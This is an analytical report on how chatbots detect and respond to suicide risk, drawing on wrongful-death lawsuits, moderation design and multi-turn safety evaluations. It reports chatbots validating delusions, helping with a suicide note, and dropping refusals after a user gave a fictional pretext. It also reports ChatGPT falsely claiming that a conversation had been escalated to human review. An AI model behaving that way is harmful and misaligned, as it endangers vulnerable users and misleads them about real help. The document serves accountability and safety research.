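In some cases the user may never have given a signal that a self-harm classifier could recognise. Joe Ceccanti, a 48-year-old from Oregon, came to believe he had made discoveries about the nature of time, and ChatGPT praised them. He gave up the chatbot, had a psychiatric breakdown, started using it again and abandoned therapy. A friend helped him stop a second time, and he later died. The lawyers' summary contains signs of delusion and isolation but no message in which he told ChatGPT he was suicidal, so software that looked only for self-harm could have worked as OpenAI intended and flagged nothing.

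The death of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon, is an even harder case. His father sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him "life was suffering and death was freedom". The family's lawyers say Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", Greek for a life lived well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

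Neither word is a risk signal, and students ask chatbots about Greek ethics every day. Someone reading the whole exchange might still have noticed that the boy was reasoning his way towards death. The lawyers' announcement mentions no explicit disclosure or flag, so the case is more about what ChatGPT allegedly taught him than about a missed warning.

### Which conversations reach a court

All of these cases come from a sample skewed toward failures. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, receives a helpline number and calls it has no reason to sue, and the conversation normally stays private. ChatGPT responded well to Alice Carrier in March 2024, by her mother's account, but those replies are publicly known only because she died more than a year later.

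The suits therefore cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. An estimate based on OpenAI's figures is that 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT responded harmfully to one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people a week, and one in ten would be 120,000. About a dozen lawsuits are compatible with either number, because most harmful replies do not lead to a death, and only a minority of deaths lead to a suit.

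The known cases also leave out failures that never became public. Relatives have to find the conversations, which a locked phone or deleted chats can prevent, and then need a lawyer willing to take the case or some other way to make it public. Sophie Rottenberg's death became known because her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote about it in *The New York Times*. Rottenberg, who was 29, had confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry and asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it alerted nobody, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

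Reiley's complaint in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is that without the chatbot, her daughter would probably have revealed more to her friends, therapist or parents. Nobody can test that belief in a single case, but it suggests that a chatbot could contribute to a death without producing the kind of shocking reply that attracts lawyers and reporters.

The similarity between the suits is also weaker evidence than it seems. The same two legal groups represent the families of Setzer, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Ceccanti, Carrier and Habib, and in the suits against OpenAI they describe the company's design choices in similar terms. The quoted messages differ from case to case and are stronger evidence, but the lawyers chose which passages to quote, as the missing hotline number in Shamblin's case illustrates.

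If the quoted messages are accurate, the lawsuits show that chatbots from two companies have produced replies that acknowledged a user's suicidal thoughts but failed to direct that person consistently towards help. There is much less evidence about flags on a named user's account.

### The cases compared

The table groups the lawsuits by the strongest evidence of detection. All entries are allegations unless they name another source.

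| Case | Signal | Evidence of detection | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software flags alleged** | | | | |
| Raine, ChatGPT | Reported attempts and plans | 377 flagged messages; replies | Referrals to help, mixed with harmful replies | Scores of uncertain origin; quoted chats |
| Gavalas, Gemini | Unclear | "Sensitive query" flags, reportedly | Crisis-line referrals, according to Google | Reported allegations |
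| **Replies suggest recognition** | | | | |
| Enneking, ChatGPT | Imminent plan | Replies about suicide and escalation | No outside help | Chats quoted by lawyers |
| Carrier, ChatGPT | About 41 disclosures | Refusal to "help you die"; crisis advice | Crisis number, then more conversation | Chats quoted in complaint |
| Shamblin, ChatGPT | Imminent plan | Replies about his intent | Late hotline number | Messages reviewed by CNN |
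| Lacey, ChatGPT | Questions about a method | Initial hesitation | Answered after a harmless explanation | Few surviving chats |
| Gordon, ChatGPT | Conversations about his death | Replies about his death, reportedly | A "suicide lullaby", reportedly | Press reports of the complaint; former partner's account |
| Setzer, Character.AI | Suicidal thoughts | Direct question about suicide | No meaningful safeguard | Screenshots in complaint |
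| Peralta, Character.AI | Suicidal thoughts | Replies to her disclosures | Continued conversation | Parents' allegations |
| **No sign of detection** | | | | |
| Ceccanti, ChatGPT | Delusions, isolation | None | Praise for his theories | Chats quoted by lawyers |
| Habib, ChatGPT | Philosophical talk of suffering | None | Continued conversation | Lawyers' and father's accounts |

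## Why could a message be flagged while the conversation continued?

A flag stops a chat only if an engineer has programmed the application to stop it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for outside developers, leaves that decision to them. It suggests filtering content, sending a request for review or acting against an account.

A product that stopped the chat at every flag might cut off its own crisis advice, because the classifier can flag good replies. OpenAI warns that a refusal "can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content".

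### Five ways to connect a flag to a conversation

Engineers can connect a flag to the chat in at least five ways, and one product may use several. The invented message from earlier, "I don't think anyone would notice if I weren't here any more", would have a different effect under each.

A filter holds back the user's message or the finished reply until the classifier has scored it. If the score passes the threshold, the user sees an error notice or a fixed crisis message instead of an answer. The filter needs no staff to review individual cases, but it slows every conversation. Checking replies takes longest because the whole reply must be generated first. OpenAI accepts a delay for some requests about cybersecurity and biology, which go through an extra check before the answer appears. A filter would also block some harmless messages by mistake, about 10,000 in every million at the 99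 per cent specificity assumed earlier.

A monitor scores a copy of the message while the chat continues, so it causes no delay. The invented message would be logged. A false alarm does little harm because the user never sees it, but a correct flag achieves nothing until a program or a person acts on it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a slow process for acting on flags, which applies to companies that build on GPT-5. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email, then loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. That schedule suits misuse that goes on for weeks, but it is too slow for a case like Joshua Enneking's, whose final countdown lasted hours.

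Engineers can also add a note to the language model's input saying that the user may be suicidal. The delay is short and the model can weigh the note against the rest of the chat, so a false alarm may only make one reply too cautious. But the note only makes a safe reply more likely and doesn't guarantee one. It would also make little difference if the model had already detected the danger, as ChatGPT's replies to Alice Carrier suggest it had.

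A router sends the conversation to a different model, perhaps one with more safety training or more time to compute an answer. The person who wrote the invented message might get a slower reply in a noticeably different tone. A novelist flagged by mistake would get an overly cautious writing assistant. Routing needs no reviewers, but it helps only if the second model handles the conversation better and receives the earlier messages.

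The last design is a queue for human review. Reviewers can catch errors that software misses, but the queue needs many trained people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million people a week who may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would take 200,000 hours a week, or about 5,000 full-time staff, not counting time spent on false alarms. The chat also continues while a case waits for review, unless the software pauses it. OpenAI sorts the cases that its systems flag, sending some to more detailed human review and dismissing others as low risk.

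OpenAI had built a complete process for acting on flags for at least one other danger, child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes classifiers that alert human experts. The company bans offending accounts and reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It could not simply have copied this process for suicide, because a ban, which protects other people from an abuser, may leave a suicidal user more alone.

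### What ChatGPT's software did in 2025

By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT filtered its own replies in addition to any monitoring of users. The company wrote in August 2025 that it automatically blocked replies that its classifiers identified as going against the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) adds that classifiers assess text, images and audio "in real time".

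A chat could continue after a user's message is flagged partly because a filter for replies checks what the model generates, not what the user wrote. Even if the message scores high for suicidal intent, a warm, sympathetic reply may contain nothing the filter would block. The Raines give scores for Adam's messages but not for ChatGPT's replies, so their figures cannot show how close the harmful replies that the filter missed came to being blocked.

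OpenAI has admitted that the classifier in this blocking layer sometimes underestimated severity. A product can use a low threshold for recording a message and a much higher one for blocking it. If OpenAI had blocked only above 90 per cent, and the replies had scored like Adam's own messages, it would have let 94 per cent of the flagged items through. A better link between flagging and blocking would not have helped with his final photograph, which his parents say scored zero. The developer tool checks images for all three self-harm categories, so the zero looks like a real miss, not the automatic zero that the tool gives images in its text-only categories.

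### The comparison with copyright

Raine and Raine argue that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations but chose not to when they involved suicide. They point out that ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because it is under copyright. It also refused Adam's request for a picture of a famous person, citing its content policy.

The book refusal almost certainly came from the language model. The refusal names the book and explains the copyright problem in ordinary sentences, and none of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's developer classifier covers copyright. The parents attribute such refusals to OpenAI's "post-training process", citing a court transcript from a copyright case. The Model Spec of 12 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) also lists refusing to reproduce song lyrics among the behaviours OpenAI wants from the model.

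The picture is harder to explain because ChatGPT's wording alone doesn't show which part of the product refused Adam. The wording would fit a separate check that rejected the request and returned an error, which the model then put into words. OpenAI blocks some images this way, including images of self-harm.

Neither example shows ChatGPT ending a conversation. The parents write that it will "refuse these requests and stop the conversation", yet in the picture refusal they quote, ChatGPT invites Adam to ask for something else. It sometimes refused questions about suicide in the same way, as it did at first on 21 March. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could end conversations automatically but chose not to do so for suicidal users. It does raise the narrower question of whether ChatGPT was trained to hold to copyright refusals more firmly, because it dropped its refusal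 on 21 March after one sentence about a fictional character. The parents do not report whether it would drop a copyright refusal under similar pressure.

### The rules for conversations about suicide

The parents also allege that OpenAI weakened its written rules twice, in May 2024 and February 2025. The table compares the texts.

| Text | Self-harm content | A user with suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
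| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" | No separate instruction in the passage the parents reproduce |
| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm", as a rule that users cannot override | Listen, encourage support, give crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation", as a default that users can override |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | The same ban, at the highest level of authority | Similar advice in more detail, with "never change or quit the conversation", at a lower level |

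The parents read the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide. Fortune (2023) described them more narrowly, as requiring ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content. For self-harm, that meant content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. Someone who writes "I want to die" is not requesting such content.

There is also evidence that ChatGPT discussed suicide with users before May 2024. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Kristie Carrier's lawsuit against the company supports this. She says ChatGPT suggested a safety plan and a helpline to her daughter in March 2024, when, by the Raines' account, it was still refusing outright to discuss suicide.

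The Raines say that from May 2024 engagement became the "primary directive". In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the ban on encouraging self-harm is a rule and takes priority over staying in the conversation, which is only a default. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in that form, though parts of it came from earlier training instructions. GPT-4o came out five days after the *Model Spec*, so the publication date does not show whether or when the model's training changed. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presents the document as guidance for researchers and AI trainers and as part of a public conversation about how models should behave.

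The parents are right that the February 2025 list of "disallowed content" includes copyright but not self-harm. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the family's case, overstates the change by claiming that OpenAI reduced the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care and try to prevent "imminent" harm. That wording is in the same part of the document, but the ban has its own heading there, keeps the words "must not" and applies whether or not the danger is imminent. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, also noted that the ban remained. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment.

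A better argument for the parents is based on another instruction, to "assume best intentions" when a request is ambiguous. Under the February text, a model may give information when a request is described one way and refuse it when described another. The text calls this "not ideal". Its section on illegal behaviour also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI did not write that sentence about suicide, but a model trained on such examples might learn to accept harmless explanations too easily. That would fit what happened with Adam Raine's fictional character and Amaurie Lacey's stated reason for his question.

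The family's summary links the February change to Adam's growing use of ChatGPT. It puts the share of his chats with self-harm language at 1.6 per cent in January, 11 per cent in March and 17 per cent in April. The rise also coincided with his suicide attempts, so the timing does not establish which caused which. The April figure is also hard to reconcile with the flag count, because 17 per cent of 300 chats a day over eleven days is about 560, more than the 377 flags for the whole period. Either the lawyers counted a much wider range of language than the classifier flagged, or 300 was a peak rather than a daily average.

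Under the February text, whatever effect it had on Adam, the model is meant to continue the conversation. In one example, a user says they might kill themselves. The reply OpenAI approves acknowledges the person's pain, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives crisis numbers. OpenAI marks a reply that changes the subject as a violation, because the assistant should help the person "feel heard" and find further support, not try to fix the problem. A classifier could therefore correctly flag the user's message while the conversation continued as intended.

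Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told Ostrovsky that the instructions to keep talking and not to encourage self-harm were contradictory. Counsellors do both every day, so the instructions are compatible in principle, but it is hard to train a model to be warm towards a person without agreeing with their plans. The instructions also set no point at which ChatGPT should do something different, whether the user has disclosed suicidal thoughts once or forty times. They do not excuse the worst replies, such as offering to help a suicidal boy write a farewell letter, which plainly breaks the ban on enabling self-harm.

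The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). That would prevent further harmful replies in that chat, but a person in crisis might feel rejected or open a new chat. A group of clinicians quoted in the amended complaint made a less drastic recommendation, that ChatGPT immediately respond to any suicidal disclosure by saying that it is not human, that it cannot give the support needed, and that the user should contact a trusted person or a crisis line.

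### False claims that a human was involved

ChatGPT has also falsely told users that their conversations had reached a human. The best-documented example did not involve a death. Allan Brooks, an entrepreneur in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and work tasks for nearly two years, according to his *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI. It then persuaded him over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery. When he realised the discovery was false, he told ChatGPT to report itself.

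Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT falsely told the user it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that the session had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". According to Adler's analysis, as described by Futurism, ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether the monitoring software has raised a flag. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT cannot file incident reports.

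These false statements result from keeping the classifier separate from the model. When a user demands a report, the model has no information about flags but still generates a plausible answer, and promises to escalate are common in the customer-service text it was trained on.

Adler also told Fortune, in a remark quoted by Winsome Marketing, that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect ChatGPT's excessive validation of Brooks, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The remark describes a monitor without a rule for acting on its results. It is unclear from the remark whether those classifiers were running on Brooks's chats at the time, and the same uncertainty applies to the Raines' flag count.

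Zane Shamblin reportedly received a similar message on the night he died, in which ChatGPT falsely said that a human was taking over. His parents' *Amended Complaint* (Shamblin and Shamblin, 2026) quotes him as writing that month that he had "interacted more with ai than people". A false promise that a human is taking over could lead someone to wait for help instead of calling for it. In an example about a stranger outside a user's home, OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec marks a comparable claim, "I'm contacting the police for you right now", as overstepping.

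A real report did not necessarily bring a response either. In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created a ChatGPT account for an imaginary thirteen-year-old in Dublin and used it to discuss self-harm and eating disorders. They sent the 20 most harmful replies to OpenAI through its online reporting form. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

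### Changes to the conversation since 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's default model and reported that it gave over 25 per cent fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The company trained GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where details could be unsafe, a method it calls "safe completions". Later that year, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. The company's router for sensitive conversations can switch models only when the software detects danger, so a missed signal leaves the user with the original model.

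In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that give ChatGPT earlier warning signs. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns. In tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50 per cent after the company's updates. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent, leaving 40 per cent of replies unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent unsafe.

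The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal in later, unrelated chats. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary conversations with and without the notes, which suggests such mistakes did not noticeably worsen everyday use.

Other companies' published measures also mostly leave the conversation open. Anthropic's classifier triggers a crisis banner while Claude continues to reply. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats, but told them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. Google's defence of Gemini in the Gavalas case relies on crisis-line referrals within the chat.

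In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under eighteen. The rule applies whether or not the company detects suicidal thoughts, but it requires the company to correctly identify which users are minors.

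## Would judging the whole conversation have caught more than judging each message?

Software that judges each message alone would probably have missed some of the danger in these cases. Adam Raine's final photograph reportedly scored zero for self-harm, and Amaurie Lacey gave ChatGPT a harmless reason for his question about a method. Anyone who had read their earlier chats would have had reason to doubt both, and software that judges the whole conversation would have the same context.

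Other messages showed risk without any context. Adam reported suicide attempts in plain words, and Zane Shamblin wrote that he had the means with him. If a classifier catches each such statement on its own, reading the whole conversation adds little, and the response to the flag matters more.

### How mild signs add up

Suppose a student uses a chatbot for coursework over three weeks. She mentions that she is hardly sleeping, and later that people would manage without her. She asks about a method of suicide and says it is for an essay. The next week she wants to find a new home for her cat, and then she asks for help finishing everything by the 14th. A classifier might reasonably score every message below its threshold because each has an ordinary explanation, even though together they amount to a disclosure, a method, preparations and a date.

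*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes how a working group of the American Association of Suicidology sorted warning signs of suicide. The group listed acute signs that call for immediate help, such as threatening suicide or looking for a way to do it. Its broader list includes hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep, which call for contacting a mental health professional.

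People also miss danger when they judge events separately. In six British reviews of domestic homicides, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. One British checklist for domestic abuse addresses this by counting "yes" answers. A case with fourteen or more normally goes to a meeting of several agencies, and practitioners can also refer one on their own judgement.

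Some researchers now consider the surrounding messages when they label risk. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) does this for 13,312 segments of Chinese group chats from 1,406 users.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how weak signs can combine. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new sign multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears in people at risk than in everyone else.

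Suppose 0.15 per cent of users are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of a possible suicidal plan or intent in a given week. The other numbers in this example are invented. The starting odds that a user is at risk are 0.15 to 99.85, or about 0.0015. If each signal is three times as likely in a user at risk as in other users, six signals multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729. That raises them to about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52 per cent.

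| Independent signals | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.45% |
| 2 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 81 | 11% |
| 5 | 243 | 27% |
| 6 | 729 | 52% |

A detector that judges each message alone never gets past 0.45 per cent, however many signals arrive.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that among users with the same level of risk, one signal does not make another more likely. But signals often share a cause. A student with exams may sleep badly, skip meals and stop seeing friends without being suicidal. If the six signals together carry only as much information as two independent ones, the probability is about 1.3 per cent.

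In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft found that risky chatbot behaviours clustered strongly in a related setting, 705 conversations from a study of delusions. They built detectors for eight such behaviours, including claiming emotions and encouraging a user to replace human relationships. Once a behaviour had appeared in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to appear in the next. Different behaviours occurred in the same reply 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as chance would predict.

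The calculation allows for some clustering, because a person at risk is more likely to show several signals. With likelihood ratios of three, however, this effect could make two signals coincide at most a third more often than chance. Akpinar and colleagues studied replies, not users' messages, so their figures cannot provide the right correction, but they do suggest that multiplying signals as if they were independent could badly overstate the risk.

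Even if the 52 per cent figure is correct, it is only the chance that a flagged person is at risk, and doesn't show how many of the people at risk would be flagged. Among a million users, 1,500 would be at risk. If each signal appeared in 90 per cent of them and 30 per cent of everyone else, 797 people at risk would show all six signals, along with 728 others. If the rates were 30 and 10 per cent, only about one person at risk would show all six, along with one other. The likelihood ratio for each signal is three in both cases, but a monitor that waited for all six would miss nearly everyone at risk in the second.

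### Counts and shares in Adam Raine's messages

Raine and Raine write that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. The number of his messages flagged rose about tenfold, but his use grew almost as fast, so the flagged share may have stayed at one or two per hundred.

Two reasonable monitors could therefore have produced different results in his case. One set to alert at ten flags a week would have done so by April at the latest, but one set to alert when flags passed 5 per cent of messages might never have done so.

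If a monitor tracks the share of messages that are flagged, homework questions lower that share without making a suicidal teenager any safer. A monitor that tracks the number of flags will produce more false alarms for heavy users. At the invented 99 per cent specificity used earlier, someone in no danger who sent 2,100 messages a week would get about 21 false flags, roughly as many as Adam reportedly had each week in April. Adam's flags were plainly not all false, since he was describing attempts. But inferring that from the count would require the classifier's false alarm rate among other heavy users, which his parents do not give.

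The choice of signal also matters. According to the family's figures, 11 per cent of Adam's chats contained self-harm language by March, so an alert set at 5 per cent would have gone off weeks before his death.

A rule that required a response to any credible report of a suicide attempt would have been simpler than either monitor. Adam's message of 22 March would have triggered it, twenty days before he died. The rule needs a classifier that can tell a report of an attempt from a general mention of suicide, but it does not need a long conversation history.

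Alice Carrier's case calls for a counter that covers more than a week. By her mother's count, she expressed suicidal thoughts a little over twice a month, so a counter that reset every week would rarely have reached two.

### Forgetting evidence and weakening safeguards

A detector can fail in a long conversation because it does not retain earlier signals. In the calculation above, if the software kept only the last two signals, its estimate would stay at 1.3 per cent however long the conversation lasted. A language model can also lose early signals when the oldest messages no longer fit into its input. Better memory can fix this, and the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026 are one attempt to provide it.

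The model can also behave less safely while all the evidence is still available to it. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post, quoted in Raine and Raine, that its safeguards worked "more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that broke its own rules.

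The trained network does not change during a chat. If the model's behavior shifts, a plausible explanation is that its input has filled up with hundreds of earlier messages, including its own warm and agreeable replies. These make similar replies more likely and can outweigh the habits learned in training. More memory would not necessarily help and might make the problem worse.

Adam's final exchange looks more like a case of safeguards weakening than of the model losing earlier messages. His parents argue that ChatGPT was "programmed to ignore this accumulated evidence" and to assume innocent intent each time. But they also quote its last reply to him, which mentions the date he had earlier set for his death. That date must have been in the model's input, and the model still answered his technical question.

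### Single prompts and longer tests

Testing a model one question at a time can hide this weakness. Raine and Raine cite OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on safety tests. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns.

They call this a success rate for "identifying" such content. In its later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI describes its main measure as whether the model avoided producing disallowed output. If the same definition applied in 2025, GPT-4o gave an unacceptable reply in about a quarter of the longer tests, and the score does not show whether the model had detected the danger.

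Longer conversations may not explain the whole drop. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had built its newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. If it built the August test the same way, GPT-4o was tested on harder cases as well as longer conversations.

Later models scored higher. The table gives the scores OpenAI published with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, on a scale where 1 is perfect. "Thinking" models take longer to compute an answer than "Instant" ones.

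| Model | Self-harm intent | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.893 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.893 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.909 | 0.950 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.959 | 0.979 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.950 |

Small differences in these scores deserve caution. In October, OpenAI reported that an update raised GPT-5's score for self-harm intent from 0.874 to 0.933, but in the November results, what appear to be the same two versions both scored 0.893. The improvement on instructions was larger.

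In 2026 OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over an extended conversation, so an early mistake can affect what follows, as it would in a real chat. The company also reported a statistically significant improvement on self-harm tests from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Peart and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that show a similar trend. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 56 per cent for Opus 4.1.

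Independent tests also found that safeguards weakened as conversations went on. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 150 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. Each conversation was stopped when the model crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would certainly be fine. The models crossed a boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the simulated patient followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies and pressed on any weakness.

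The fixed script grew more demanding as it went on, so the timing of the breaches partly reflects the script, not just the length of the chat. Most breaches were excessive reassurance, which is less serious than self-harm advice. In a more hostile setting, *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that nearly all responses were safe at first, but about 45 per cent were by the eleventh step.

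### The same signs, together or apart

Peart and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, isolated the effect of spreading signs of distress across a conversation. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user revealed five signs of distress, either all in the last message or scattered through the chat. The support workers decided what a good reply would be, from gently suggesting support to pausing the task.

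Across more than 7,400 conversations, the models met that standard at these rates:

| Models | Signs in one message | Signs spread through the chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The models received the same five signs in both versions, so access to the whole conversation was not enough for most of them. The gap was much smaller for the Claude models, which suggests that long chats don't inevitably cause the problem.

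The experiment is a limited guide to the death cases. The researchers meant each sign to fall short of a crisis, whereas several of the users who died had stated their intentions openly. The concentrated version also put the signs in the message the model was answering, so part of the gap may come from models giving more weight to recent text. Because the researchers judged replies, a low score could mean either that a model missed the pattern or that it represented the pattern internally but carried on with the task.

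Peart and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Liu and colleagues tested how three assistants responded to suicide risk when given the same user messages in three formats. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7 per cent of cases when they received the messages separately, 50 per cent when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and 87.5 per cent when the researchers combined them into one prompt.

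This is some of the most direct evidence on whether context helps, and it suggests that how software presents warning signs matters more than whether they are available. A short note that gathers scattered signs in one place makes them easier to assess, which may be why safety summaries improved ChatGPT's replies in OpenAI's tests.

Recognition and response can also move in opposite directions. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Forty-three therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The order varied between clients so that no particular sequence would decide the result. The participants then assessed 829 replies.

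As disclosures accumulated, the model acknowledged the risk more often, with the odds rising by 62 per cent about every two turns. Invitations to keep talking appeared in 14 per cent of its replies overall, but by the seventh turn it was only 16 per cent as likely to offer one as at the start. Judd and colleagues consider this decline a hazard because withdrawal can make a person feel dismissed. In the death cases, ChatGPT allegedly failed in nearly the opposite way, by continuing to invite users to talk.

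Researchers disagree about which behaviour is safer. Peart and colleagues describe what appears to be the same result, but present the 14 per cent of replies that encouraged further conversation as a shortcoming. A conversation-level detector cannot settle this disagreement, because it can show that risk has risen but not what the chatbot should do next.

### Software that reads the conversation

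A detector that judges whole conversations first needs good readings of individual messages. Krishnan and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's moderation scores were poor at grading Reddit posts by severity, repeated the test on 405 single sentences written by clinicians. The scores' F1 for separating milder from more severe statements fell from 0.860 to between 0.40 and 0.43, because they rated many milder statements as severe. Language models given a clinical rubric agreed with the clinicians' four severity levels at 0.80 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.40 for the moderation scores. Adding up many of those inflated scores would have magnified the error.

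*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that reads each message together with everything before it. A small classifier flags possible risk, and a reasoning model checks each flag. If the reasoning model confirms the danger, the software adds a safety protocol to the chatbot's input. Most of the authors work for Sword Health, which developed the system.

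Five psychologists assessed 662 simulated conversations. When judged on whether it flagged a conversation at all, the system caught 92 per cent of the risky conversations and correctly left 85 per cent of the safe ones unflagged. When judged turn by turn, it caught only 57 per cent of the risky turns and correctly left 96 per cent of the safe ones unflagged.

The same detector, with the same access to earlier messages, produced both the 92 and the 57 per cent figures, so the difference between them does not measure the advantage of reading the whole conversation. To measure that, researchers would need to run one detector on the same conversations with and without the earlier turns. The difference shows that the detector often agreed with the psychologists that a conversation was risky but not about when it became so. It first detected the danger at the same turn as they did in 55 per cent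 of risky conversations, and two or more turns later in 21 per cent. A delay of two turns may be harmless in a conversation that lasts several weeks but serious when the user is close to suicide.

The protocol had a clearer effect on replies. It raised the estimated chance that GPT-5-chat would respond properly to a danger from 62.9 to 88.5 per cent, and for Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, from 28.3 to 87.5 per cent. Both models already had the earlier conversation, so the added instructions changed how they used the evidence. Detection was no worse in chats of eleven to eighteen turns than in chats of up to ten, but only 47 of the 400 conversations in that analysis were in the longer group. None of this tests a history like Adam's, which lasted months.

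Whole conversations can also be hard for people to judge consistently. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* for VERA-MH, a safety evaluation from the mental health company Spring Health. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each chatbot on five questions, including whether it detected possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model using the same rating form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

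These results suggest that software can apply a clinical checklist to a finished conversation about as consistently as clinicians do. But the software graded the chatbot afterwards, which is easier than deciding during a chat whether a user is in danger. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers scored each exchange separately and found that the average closely tracked the score for the full conversation. If the same were true of users' messages, a running average might catch most of what judging the whole conversation would. But the researchers were scoring chatbots' behaviour, and they acknowledge that their method cannot show how earlier context changes the meaning of a later exchange, which is what mattered for Lacey's question and Adam's photograph.

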